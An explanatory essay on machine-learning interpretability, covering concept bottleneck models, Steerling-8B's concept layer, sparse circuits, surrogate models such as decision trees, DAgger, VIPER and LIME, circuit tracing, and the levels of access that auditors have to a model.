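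For the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The jointly trained model had a typical error of 0.418 on the severity scale, against 0.441 for a standard network. The bottleneck did reduce accuracy in a second task, with 200 bird species and 112 attributes such as wing colour. There the jointly trained model misclassified 19.9 per cent of photographs, against 17.5 per cent for the standard network. When Koh and colleagues trained the bottleneck model's two parts separately, its error rose to 24.0 per cent. Joint training kept the error lower by letting the model adjust the concepts to suit the task.

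They also tested whether one could get the same concepts out of a standard network afterwards, using linear probes. The probes got 9.3 per cent of the bird attributes wrong, and the jointly trained bottleneck 3.1 per cent. This is probably the strongest result in the paper in favour of built-in explanations, since a post-hoc method can only find a concept that the model has happened to learn. (The bird figures flatter the method a little. The labels give every bird of a species the same attributes, so the model has to learn what crows look like in general and not what is visible in this photograph.)

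The explanation starts at the concepts, so if the radiologist asks why the model detected a bone spur, she still has to explain an ordinary deep network. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. The need for hand-labelled concepts was another obstacle, but *CHOQOLATE* (2026) describes how models that match images with text, especially CLIP, have removed it.

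### A language model with a concept layer

Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, applies the idea to text. The company Guide Labs released it in February 2026, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) described its design and training in August.

The team first needed concept labels for more than a trillion tokens, too many for people to write. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, and the team grouped the 14 million distinct tags into clusters, discarded the incoherent ones and merged near-duplicates. This left 33,732 named concepts, which a smaller model then used to label the whole training corpus. To check that the concepts meant something to people, the team showed annotators only the words most typical of a concept. The annotators found a recognisable idea in 55 per cent of cases and noise in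 17 per cent.

The concept layer sits between the transformer and the final step that scores possible next tokens. It takes the transformer's last internal vector $h$ and splits it into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon.$$

The vector $\hat{k}$ is a sum over the named concepts, each with a learned direction and an activation between 0 and 1. The vector $\hat{u}$ is a similar sum over about 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model develops by itself, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual, meaning whatever remains. The model's score for a token, its *logit*, depends linearly on $h$, so it splits in the same way. If $W_y$ is the output vector for token $y$, then

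$$\ell_y = \hat{k} \cdot W_y + \hat{u} \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y.$$

Suppose Steerling reads a loan applicant's letter and is about to write "approve". A named concept, "loan guarantors", contributes $+2.1$ to the logit, an unnamed concept contributes $-0.6$, and the residual contributes $+0.5$:

$$2.1 - 0.6 + 0.5 = 2.0.$$

The analyst can therefore predict, before running any experiment, that removing the guarantor concept would lower the logit to $2.0 - 2.1 = -0.1$. If she then switches the concept off in this layer and holds the other two terms fixed, she gets exactly $-0.1$. She can't predict the rest of the reply this way, because a different first word may change everything the model writes next.

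The three parts would add up to $h$ even if the concepts were random, because the residual is defined as $\varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$. The usefulness of the split therefore depends on the training. Madsen and colleagues add three losses to the usual one for predicting text. The concept loss rewards the model for activating the labelled concepts. The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones miss, so that little is left for the residual. The independence loss discourages unnamed concepts that duplicate named ones. The team also switches the residual off at random during training to limit how much the model relies on it.

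The labels apply to whole passages rather than particular words, so the concept loss uses the probability that the concept appears at least once in the passage. If the activations at three words are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, that probability is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.8 \approx 0.78$.

### Masking as a trained form of absence

When an analyst removes the applicant's income, she has to put something in its place, and an ordinary model may never have seen that replacement during training. Steerling avoids this problem because it is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in blanks, while most language models learn to predict the next token. During training, the team replaces a random share of the tokens with a special mask token, and the model has to restore them. It therefore learns to treat the mask as missing information, so the analyst can mask the income and see how the logit changes.

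This seems an advantage over blank fields and zero vectors. But the team computes input attributions with integrated gradients, using the mask as the baseline. Madsen and colleagues write that the model was trained on the states along the path from the mask's vector to the word's, but the training they describe covers only the two ends. The vectors in between represent neither a mask nor a word, so the problem of unfamiliar inputs is reduced but not eliminated.

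Steerling can also retrieve passages from its training data that resemble an output. The team says this measures similarity and doesn't show whether those passages caused the output.

### Five conditions

Madsen and colleagues call a model *inherently interpretable* if its training makes a given kind of attribution meet five conditions. Whether a model qualifies depends on the permitted interventions, the tolerance for error and the minimum coverage, all of which the designer has to state.

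| Condition | What it requires | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The attributed variable is part of the computation that produces the output. | The guarantor concept is one of the terms in the logit. |
| Agreement | The attribution predicts the effect of an intervention, within the tolerance. | Switching the concept off gives $-0.1$, as predicted. |
| Validity | Training prepared the model for the intervention. | The model has often seen masked words. |
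| Interpretation | The description given to people accurately says what the variable encodes. | The concept labelled "loan guarantors" really is about guarantors. |
| Coverage | The attributed variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the designer reports the rest. | The two concepts account for 2.7 of the 3.2 points of total contribution. |

The additive layer provides nativeness and agreement, at least for changes made in that layer, and masking provides validity for changes to the input. Interpretation and coverage depend on how well the training went. A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objected that training on concept labels could make the model look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. The additive layer seems to rule that out, because each concept's contribution is part of the logit, but a concept could still carry information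 that its label doesn't describe.

Guide Labs calculates coverage by adding up the sizes of the contributions, ignoring their signs, and taking the share that doesn't come from the residual. In the example this is $2.7/3.2$, or 84 per cent. But the 2.7 includes the unnamed concept, and the analyst doesn't know what that concept means. The guarantor concept alone accounts for $2.1/3.2$, or 66 per cent. Steerling's reported coverage of 88 per cent, before instruction training, also includes its unnamed concepts.

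Madsen and colleagues also give an argument for built-in explanations that holds even if post-hoc explanations are accurate. Two training runs can produce models that perform equally well but work differently inside, so even a perfectly faithful post-hoc explanation describes only the model that one run happened to produce. With their recipe, the models still differ between runs, but the list of concepts, the meaning of absence and the way of computing attributions stay the same. That would help a regulator compare successive versions of a model, but it matters less to the refused applicant, who wants to know about the particular model used in his case.

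### What the concept layer costs

To find out whether the concept layer makes models worse, the Guide Labs team trained ordinary next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the layer. For each of these four families, they trained four to six model sizes at each of four compute budgets, and fitted a curve at each budget to find the size with the lowest loss. Then they measured how that lowest loss falls as the budget grows.

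The loss fell slightly faster with compute when the layer was included, whereas a growing penalty would have made it fall more slowly. For next-token models, the best loss was proportional to $C^{-0.060}$ without the layer and $C^{-0.070}$ with it, where $C$ is the amount of compute. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 13 per cent without the layer and 15 per cent with it. The team doesn't claim that concepts make a model learn faster. The concept list has a fixed size, so the layer takes up about 89 per cent of a model with 10 million parameters and only 4 per cent of Steerling, which puts the smallest models at an unusual disadvantage. The team interprets the results as showing a small, fixed penalty. The experiments are evidence against a penalty that grows over the range tested, but the fitted limits are too uncertain to extrapolate far beyond it.

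The small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, fairly close to the measured 2.72. The team's measures of interpretability also improved with compute. In larger runs, for example, more of the prediction went through the concepts, and the tokens each concept promoted fitted its label better, at least according to the language model judge.

On seven standard benchmarks, Steerling scored 51.6 on average. The paper compares it with six open models of similar size, most of them from 2023 and 2024, and puts it within about 10 per cent of their average, although each had used 2 to 16 times more compute. (The release announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), had made a similar claim about models trained on 2 to 7 times more data.) Their averages range from 48.2 for LLaMA2 7B to 67.3 for OLMo 2 7B, with a mean of 57.8, so Steerling is close to the mean but well below the best model.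 The gap was larger after the team trained Steerling to follow instructions. It then scored 33.6, against a mean of 45.4 for five peers, and beat only LLaMA2. These peers also differ from Steerling in their data and architecture, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the concept layer.

The team's decision to keep the residual suggests that a fuller explanation would reduce capability further. Without the residual, every prediction would have gone through the concepts, and coverage would have been 100 per cent by construction. The team tried removing it in a small model but kept it because the loss of capability was too large.

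They also had trouble controlling the model through its concepts. After the main training run, they tried to steer it towards a topic by adding the concept's direction to its internal vectors. This brought out the topic more strongly than a prompt did, but the text got worse, and about a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. The training had not included such changes, so the team added short training phases that did. The combined score for topic and quality rose from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2, roughly what simple prompting had achieved on the earlier version.

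All these figures come from Guide Labs' reports on its own model. Other papers have begun to use Steerling, but using the model doesn't verify the figures. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) used Steerling's concept attributions to study why the model became more overconfident when its prompts contained examples that pushed it towards action. The largest shifts were in generic concepts about procedure and reasoning, even though the prompts were medical. A concept layer should make findings like this possible, but the experiment relies on the attributions without testing them. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) also uses the concept layer, and describes its 33,732 concepts as coming from a medical atlas. Guide Labs counts only 8 per cent of them as medical, so a poor result on medical questions could reflect the choice of concepts as much as the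 architecture.

### Training a model with few connections

Steerling's concept layer explains only the last step of the computation. The transformer that produces $h$ is about as hard to read as any other, and Madsen and colleagues explicitly don't claim that the whole model is understandable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) aim to follow the computation from beginning to end by training models in which most of the weights are zero. A neuron with only a few connections can't spread a concept across hundreds of others, so people have a better chance of working out what it does.

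The researchers start with a normal dense network. After each training step, they keep only the largest weights in each matrix by absolute value and set the rest to zero. They gradually keep fewer weights, until only about one in a thousand is nonzero in the sparsest models. They also allow only about one in four activations to be nonzero.

The models learn from Python code, and the team tests them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, the team looks for the smallest *circuit*, a set of components and connections that can do the task on its own. To find it, they put a switch on every component and train the switches to keep the task loss low with as few components as possible. Switching a component off means freezing it at its average activation over the training data, so it no longer responds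 to the input.

Gao and colleagues then show that the circuit is both sufficient and necessary for the task. The model still does the task when they freeze everything outside the circuit, but performance collapses when they remove the circuit and leave the rest intact. The sparse models' circuits are roughly 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predict code equally well.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 components and 9 connections. It works in two steps:

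1. An early layer reads the opening quotation mark and activates two neurons. One is a "quote detector", which is positive for either kind of mark. The other is a "quote type classifier", which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head, which copies information between positions in the text, uses the detector to decide where to look and the classifier to decide what to copy. From the end of the string it looks back to the opening mark, copies the type, and so raises the score of the matching closing mark.

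This circuit is a far more complete explanation than an attribution, which would show that the opening mark mattered but not how the model found it or what it did with it. Still, the two neurons and the channels that the attention head uses have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses only 9 of them. Some of these components also respond to other things in the training data.

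A circuit for closing nested lists provides a harder test, because the researchers used it to predict a failure. The model must write either one closing bracket or two. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages the result over the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. If this is right, a long list should dilute the average and cause the model to write one bracket where two are needed. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

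At a fixed total size, making a model sparser makes its circuits easier to understand but its predictions worse. Gao and colleagues measured this trade-off in their sparse models; Rudin had called it a myth for structured data. Larger sparse models do better on both counts, but Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas Steerling has 8 billion parameters. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the capabilities of the best systems. They also analysed three circuits by hand, and each took about a day of a researcher's time, even though they were chosen because they looked simple. Partly because of these limits, they have started to train sparse models with "bridges" to existing dense ones.

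## The case for interpretable surrogates

A points system or a concept bottleneck can't explain the old model's refusals. The engineers can instead leave the deployed model unchanged and fit a surrogate to its answers, using a model small enough for a person to read in full.

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, compare extracting a decision tree from a complex model with two alternatives. A data scientist can deploy an interpretable model and validate it directly, though in their view this often reduces accuracy. She can instead deploy a complex model and explain each prediction separately, but she has to validate every prediction. If she extracts a tree from the complex model, she keeps the accurate model and has only the tree to check. Suppose a bank's model penalises certain postcodes. A counterfactual might reveal this to an applicant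 who asks, whereas an analyst would see a split on postcode near the top of the tree before anyone complained.

A surrogate's outputs are also unusually easy to test. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that nobody knows the true explanation of a prediction, so there is no straightforward way to score an explanation for correctness. But anyone with query access can count how often a tree $T$ gives the same answer as the target $f$ on a set $X$ of inputs that she held back:

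$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}\bigl[T(x) = f(x)\bigr].$$

The target's predictions serve as the answers, so the analyst doesn't need to know which applicants later repaid their loans. Comparing the two models' predictions tests prediction fidelity, but a high score doesn't show whether the models rely on the same inputs.

### Growing a tree from a model's answers

An analyst can fit a tree to a few hundred recorded decisions with standard software, but each level of splits leaves fewer decisions in each branch. Bastani and colleagues worked with a model that predicted diabetes risk from 384 features, and had 404 patients for training. After four levels of splits, an average branch contains about 25 patients, too few to choose the next split reliably.

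They solve this by generating synthetic patients from an estimate of how the features are distributed. The tree is built from the top down. To split a branch, they sample new patients who satisfy all the conditions leading to it, classify them with the target model, and choose the split that best separates the classes. They measure separation with the Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each class. If the target model classifies half the patients in a branch as high risk, the impurity is $1 - (0.5^2 + 0.5^2) = 0.5$. Splitting them into two equal groups, one 90 per cent high risk and the other 10 per cent, would reduce it to $1 - (0.9^2 + 0.1^2) = 0.18$ in each group.

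A surrogate tree of 31 nodes takes tens of thousands of queries to build, at 1,000 or more per split. LIME uses 5,000 by default to explain one prediction, so the tree probably requires fewer queries overall for anyone who wants more than a dozen or so explanations.

With enough samples, the method converges on the tree that it would have built from unlimited data. That tree may still differ from the target model, because there may be no tree of that size that matches it. When Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the diabetes model with 20,000 samples per estimate, an average pair shared only 67 per cent of their splits, compared with 25 per cent for an older method. Two analysts could therefore end up reading somewhat different trees. People do seem able to read them, though. In a study where 46 graduate students worked out counterfactuals and found high-risk groups, the trees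 were at least as easy to interpret as rule lists and similar models.

Text has no ready-made columns for a decision tree to split on. In *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026) instead use typical sentences, or *prototypes*, to train a surrogate for language models that classify text. In their example, the language model has classified a hotel review as positive. The review's first sentence has a similarity of 0.92 to a prototype about cleanliness with a weight of 0.95, so it adds $0.92 \times 0.95 = 0.87$ to the positive score. Sentences about the service and the breakfast add 0.70 and 0.45, for a total of 2.02. The surrogate needs as few as 128 examples. Wei and colleagues also tried it on GPT-4o-mini, a closed model.

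They train the surrogate on the target's answers and also use attributions computed for the target to steer the surrogate's attention towards the words the target relied on. This is a sensible response to the worry that a surrogate gives the same answers for different reasons, but it makes the surrogate depend on a post-hoc explanation of the target. The surrogate may learn any mistakes in those attributions. If the attributions are right, the analyst already had an explanation, though perhaps one that was harder to read.

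### Copying an agent's actions

An agent such as a robot or a game-playing program is harder to copy than a model that evaluates loan applications, because each of the agent's actions affects the situation it faces next. A loan applicant's form doesn't depend on how the model treated the previous applicant.

The agent's *policy* $\pi^*$ is the rule that assigns an action to each state, and $\pi$ is a tree that imitates it. If a tree fitted only to the agent's recorded states and actions controls the robot and makes one mistake, it may enter a state that the agent never visited, where it has no training data and is likely to make another. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a worst case in which a copy that errs in a share $\epsilon$ of the agent's states makes up to $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over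 $T$ steps. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 50$, that is up to 25 mistakes, compared with an average of 0.5 if errors were independent.

Ross and colleagues therefore want a policy that does well in the states it reaches by itself:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi}\bigl[\ell(s, \pi)\bigr].$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of permitted policies, such as all trees up to a certain size, and the loss $\ell$ penalises actions that differ from the agent's. The important part is $d_\pi$, the distribution of states that the copy visits when it is in control. Nobody can sample those states before the copy exists, so Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), alternates between training the copy and collecting new states:

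1. Run the agent, record its states and actions, and fit a first tree.
2. Let the tree act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the agent what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data and fit a new tree.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the tree that does best in validation.

With DAgger, the copy's extra cost grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$ under certain assumptions, including that the agent can recover from any single mistake at limited cost. The proof requires a convex loss, which decision trees don't have, so for them DAgger is a well-motivated heuristic without a guarantee.

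Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, use DAgger purely for explanation. One of their test cases is a simulated rescue team in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. They distil the engineer's policy into a tree and extract the path from root to leaf for the action they want to explain. A language model then turns the path into a sentence or two. If the path only checks which rooms are unexplored, although there is rubble in view, the explanation might be that the engineer is prioritizing exploration. In an earlier version, *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) wrote that the path shows rules the agent "may" have used, because the tree only approximates the agent.

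It's less clear why a tree that never acts needs DAgger. An analyst who wants to explain the engineer's actual moves cares about the states the engineer visits, which are already in the recordings. The objective in Zhang and colleagues' 2025 paper averages over the agent's own states, even though DAgger also trains on states the tree visits. Those extra states could help answer questions about what the agent would have done elsewhere, but collecting them requires access to the agent throughout training. The 2023 version used only recorded runs.

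### Explaining a model or replacing it

A year after the diabetes paper, Osbert Bastani used a very similar kind of tree for a different purpose. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) extract a tree from a neural network to replace the network. They want to prove that a controller is safe, which is usually impractical for a deep network and much easier for a tree.

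Their algorithm, VIPER, adds a sense of what is at stake to DAgger. It uses the network's estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The weight of a state is the difference between the best and worst actions available there:

$$w(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

In the video game Pong, it hardly matters where the paddle goes while the ball is far away. If the best action is worth 10 and the worst 9.9, the state's weight is the difference, 0.1. When the ball is about to get past the paddle, the values might be 10 and 0, so the weight is 10. VIPER is 100 times as likely to draw this second state as a training example. The resulting trees have fewer than 1,000 nodes, about a tenth the size of DAgger's, and play as well as the network.

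For a simplified version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues translated the game and the tree into linear inequalities, then used a solver to search for any starting position from which the ball would fail to return safely to the upper half of the screen. The solver found one, and they fixed the problem by making the paddle slightly longer. An analyst who had only watched the tree win games might never have noticed the problem.

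Once the tree controls the paddle, its path correctly explains every move, because the tree made the move. This is true however closely the tree matches the network, but the tree still has to play well. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) objects that extracted trees perform poorly when no tree can approximate the original closely. A tree that replaces the original is no longer a surrogate in the sense used here, and its explanations are built in.

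VIPER's weighting also works better for replacing a network than for explaining it. When the choice of action matters little, the tree can move left where the network would have moved right, and lose nothing. But someone who wants to know why the network moved right would then see the tree's path to moving left. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) addresses this by using two terms to train a simple linear policy to imitate a financial trading agent. One term makes the copy concentrate on the rare moments when prices jump and most of the profit is at stake. The other penalises any difference from the agent's action probabilities, however little money depends on it.

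### LIME

A linear model is usually a bad copy of a neural network as a whole, but it may describe the network fairly well near a single input. That is the idea behind LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*

The analyst first chooses parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. She represents each altered copy $z$ of the input $x$ by a list $z'$ of ones and zeros, where 1 means that a part is present and 0 that she has removed it. She removes random sets of parts, queries the target on each copy, and weights the copy by its closeness to the original:

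$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\bigl(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\bigr).$$

$D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as copies become less similar. (Ribeiro and colleagues' $\pi_x$ is a weight and has nothing to do with the policies above.) She then looks for the simple model $g$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{g \in G}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

The sum measures how badly $g$ reproduces the target's outputs, giving more weight to mistakes on close copies. $\Omega$ penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues use a linear $g$ with at most $K$ nonzero coefficients. They choose the $K$ parts with the lasso, a standard selection method, and then fit their coefficients by least squares.

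In one example from the LIME paper, a classifier distinguishes newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME showed, as the accuracy figure alone did not, that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, almost all of them about atheism.

The loan model that approves anyone with a high income *or* a guarantor shows what the weighting does. The applicant has both. Suppose the analyst queries all four versions of his application once, that each removal halves the weight, and that she also allows $g$ a constant term. The weights are then 1 for the real application, $\tfrac{1}{2}$ for each version with one feature missing, and $\tfrac{1}{4}$ for the version with neither. The best linear fit is

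$$g = \tfrac{4}{9} + \tfrac{1}{3}\,\text{income} + \tfrac{1}{3}\,\text{guarantor}.$$

Even on four points, this surrogate matches the target only roughly. It gives $\tfrac{10}{9}$ for the real application, where the target gives 1, and $\tfrac{4}{9}$ for the version with neither, where the target gives 0. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring this error on the altered copies and reporting it to the user, so she would know that no straight line fits well here.

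If each removal multiplies the weight by $r$ instead of $\tfrac{1}{2}$, the coefficient for income is

$$\frac{\bigl[f(1,1) - f(0,1)\bigr] + r\,\bigl[f(1,0) - f(0,0)\bigr]}{1 + r} = \frac{r}{1+r}.$$

When $r$ is close to 0, only the nearest copies count, and the coefficient approaches the leave-one-out score of 0. When $r = 1$, all four versions count equally, and the coefficient is $\tfrac{1}{2}$, the same as the Shapley value in a comparison with someone who has neither. The analyst's choice of $\sigma$ therefore moves LIME's coefficient between the results of two seemingly separate methods.

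The formula also shows why LIME is hard to classify. Ribeiro and colleagues define an explanation as a model, and Molnar and colleagues list LIME as a local surrogate. Yet each square bracket is an experiment on the deployed model, in which the analyst removes the applicant's income and records the change in the output. The coefficient is a weighted average of two such experiments, and she could compute it without mentioning a second model. This is a problem for anyone who argues by elimination that we should reject surrogates and query the original instead. If an explanation is suspect because it fits a simple model to the target's outputs, LIME is suspect too. If LIME is acceptable because its numbers summarise those outputs, a tree grown from queries is acceptable for the same reason, although its queries come from across the input space while LIME's are usually closer to the case in question.

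### Anthropic's replacement model

Trees and linear models imitate a target model's outputs without copying its internal steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a surrogate that copies a language model layer by layer. The paper starts from the usual structure of a transformer, in which attention layers move information between positions in the text and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each position separately. MLP neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

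A *transcoder* is a separate network that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, using a large number of features of which only a few are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds one activation vector, but a transcoder imitates a step of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues use a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $\mathbf{x}^\ell$ is the model's running total of information at layer $\ell$, the features and the predicted MLP output are

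$$\mathbf{a}^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^\ell\bigr), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^\ell$ and the real output $\mathbf{y}^\ell$, summed over the layers, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models, the largest transcoder had 30 million features.

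The cross-layer design makes explanations shorter. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in the first layer. The shorter explanation is easier to read, but it is less accurate if the original model passes the concept from layer to layer.

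The *replacement model* is the original language model with the transcoder in place of its MLP layers. Small errors accumulate from layer to layer, so it isn't a close enough copy by itself. In a small test model, even the best version chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore make two changes.

They run the original model on the prompt, record the transcoder's error at each layer and position, $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^\ell = \mathbf{y}^\ell - \hat{\mathbf{y}}^\ell$, and add these *error terms* back in. All the replacement model's outputs then match the original's exactly on this prompt, which keeps the analyst from explaining why the replacement wrote a word that the original never wrote. But as with the residual in Steerling, the outputs would match even if the transcoder were random, so an exact match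 is no evidence that the features are right.

The second change is to freeze the attention patterns, the numbers that determine how much information flows from one position to another, at the values they had in the original run. Normally these numbers depend on the features themselves, so one feature's effect on another isn't a fixed quantity. Once they are frozen, along with the scaling factors that the model uses to normalise its vectors, the direct effects between features simply add up. The effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is

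$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is a constant for this prompt. Suppose a "loan guarantor" feature has an activation of 3.0 and a weight of 0.4 towards an "approve" feature, a "low income" feature has an activation of 2.0 and a weight of $-0.3$, and the error terms contribute 0.5. The "approve" feature then receives $1.2 - 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1$, and becomes active if its threshold is lower than that. *DifFRACT* applies the same construction (2026) to an image generator, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* applies it (2026) to an open model that takes both images and text.

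An *attribution graph* shows these effects as arrows between the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it. Pruning typically removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph's three main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each goes through features for writing that word's first letter, and they meet at a feature for writing "DAG".

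Both changes limit what the graph can explain. Nothing leads into an error term, so the analyst can't trace it back. And a graph with frozen attention shows what information moved but not why. Given a text about visiting Aunt Sally that breaks off after a second "Aunt", Claude predicts "Sally". The graph shows that it did so because "Sally" occurred earlier, but not why the model attended to the word that had followed the first "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues treat the graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model.

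Researchers can't build this surrogate through an API, because they need the inputs and outputs of every MLP layer to train the transcoder and the model's weights to calculate the arrows. So a company can build one for its own models, and outsiders can build one for models whose weights are public.

### An open model in place of a closed one

Outsiders who want to understand a closed language model can also study an open one in its place. If a closed model rejects an applicant's letter, an auditor can give the same letter to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. She can compute gradients, patch activations and draw attribution graphs on that model as often as she likes. She still needs these methods because the open model may be just as opaque.

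Nobody has trained this kind of surrogate to copy the target, so the auditor has to hope that two models with similar architectures, trained on similar text, will learn to do things in similar ways. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes universality, roughly the idea that different networks develop the same features and circuits, among the core hypotheses of research on the internals of models. It is still only a hypothesis, and the auditor can't test it on a model she can't open. She can compare the two models' answers, and delete the same sentences from both prompts to see whether the answers shift in the same way, as Chlenski and colleagues do.

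*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) illustrates what open weights make possible. Anthropic's researchers had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes picks a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it. Hanna and Ameisen looked for similar planning in five open Qwen-3 models. When the largest had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" were active before it wrote "an". Setting such features to zero made the models less likely to choose "an" where it was correct. In rhyming couplets, however, even the larger models seldom planned far ahead. The study was about how planning develops with model size and didn't use Qwen as a stand-in for Claude, but an auditor who did would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how Claude writes rhymes.

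### What each surrogate copies

| Surrogate | Access to the target | Scope | What it copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global tree | Queries; DAgger needs them throughout training | All inputs or states | Outputs or actions |
| LIME | Queries, often thousands per explanation | One input | Outputs on altered versions of that input |
| Replacement model | Weights and activations | Transcoder: all inputs; attribution graph: one prompt | The output of each MLP layer |
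| Open-weight stand-in | None, or queries to compare answers | All inputs | Nothing by design |

An outsider can build a decision tree or a LIME explanation, but both show only how the target model responds to inputs. To copy the target's intermediate steps, a researcher needs enough access to study the target directly, so the surrogate's advantage is that it is easier to read. Ameisen and colleagues' surrogate also keeps the target's attention layers, so it is partly the target itself. An auditor can inspect every intermediate step of an open-weight stand-in, but a different model made the decision.

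## How many models can be explained from the inside?

An auditor usually studies an open stand-in because she can't see inside the model that made the decision. The same lack of access is the basis for the first premise of the argument by elimination, that methods requiring internal access can be used on few models. Whether the premise is true depends on who wants the explanation. It is mostly true for an applicant's lawyer but false for the engineers who built the model.

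Some methods also work only on certain architectures, even when access is permitted. A decision tree's output changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and integrated gradients can't explain it. Direct logit attribution needs layers that add their outputs to a running total. Leave-one-out works on anything that accepts an input and returns an output, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) lists this independence from a model's inner workings as one advantage of auditing through queries. Architectural limits matter to a bank that replaces a neural network with decision trees, but they matter less for language models because most of them are transformers.

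An analyst with full access to a suitable model can still lack a tool needed to explain it. Gradients and activation patching require only the model, but someone has to train a sparse autoencoder or transcoder before the analyst can use it.

### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call access *black-box* if an auditor can only query the model. With *white-box* access, she can also read the weights, activations and gradients, and fine-tune the model (train it further on her own examples). *Grey-box* access covers everything in between, such as access to log-probabilities. *Outside-the-box* access covers the training data, source code, documentation and the company's own test results. White-box access typically doesn't include the training data.

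| What the auditor has | What she can do |
|---|---|
| Text answers | Ask the model for its reasons, search for counterfactuals by trial and error, count how often an answer changes when she deletes a sentence, fit a surrogate |
| Log-probabilities | Measure directly how far each deletion shifts the log-odds |
| Gradients and activations | Compute integrated gradients, train probes and sparse autoencoders, patch activations |
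| Weights | All of the above, on her own computers |
| Training data | Look for the examples that taught the model a behaviour |

A company can keep its weights secret and still let outsiders explain its model from the inside. Casper and colleagues describe *de facto white-box* access, which lets an auditor run any procedure on the model except copying its weights. They also suggest secure research rooms and legal agreements, which auditors in other industries already use.

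Log-probabilities may look like a small concession, but they save a lot of queries. Suppose a language model approves a loan applicant's letter with probability 0.80, and with probability 0.75 once the auditor deletes a sentence. If the API returns log-probabilities, she needs one query for each version. If it returns only text, she has to submit each version many times and count the approvals. The standard error of a share $p$ estimated from $n$ answers is

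$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

so she needs about 1,600 answers to get it down to 0.01. For a letter of 20 sentences, the original and its 20 altered versions take $21 \times 1{,}600 = 33{,}600$ queries instead of 21.

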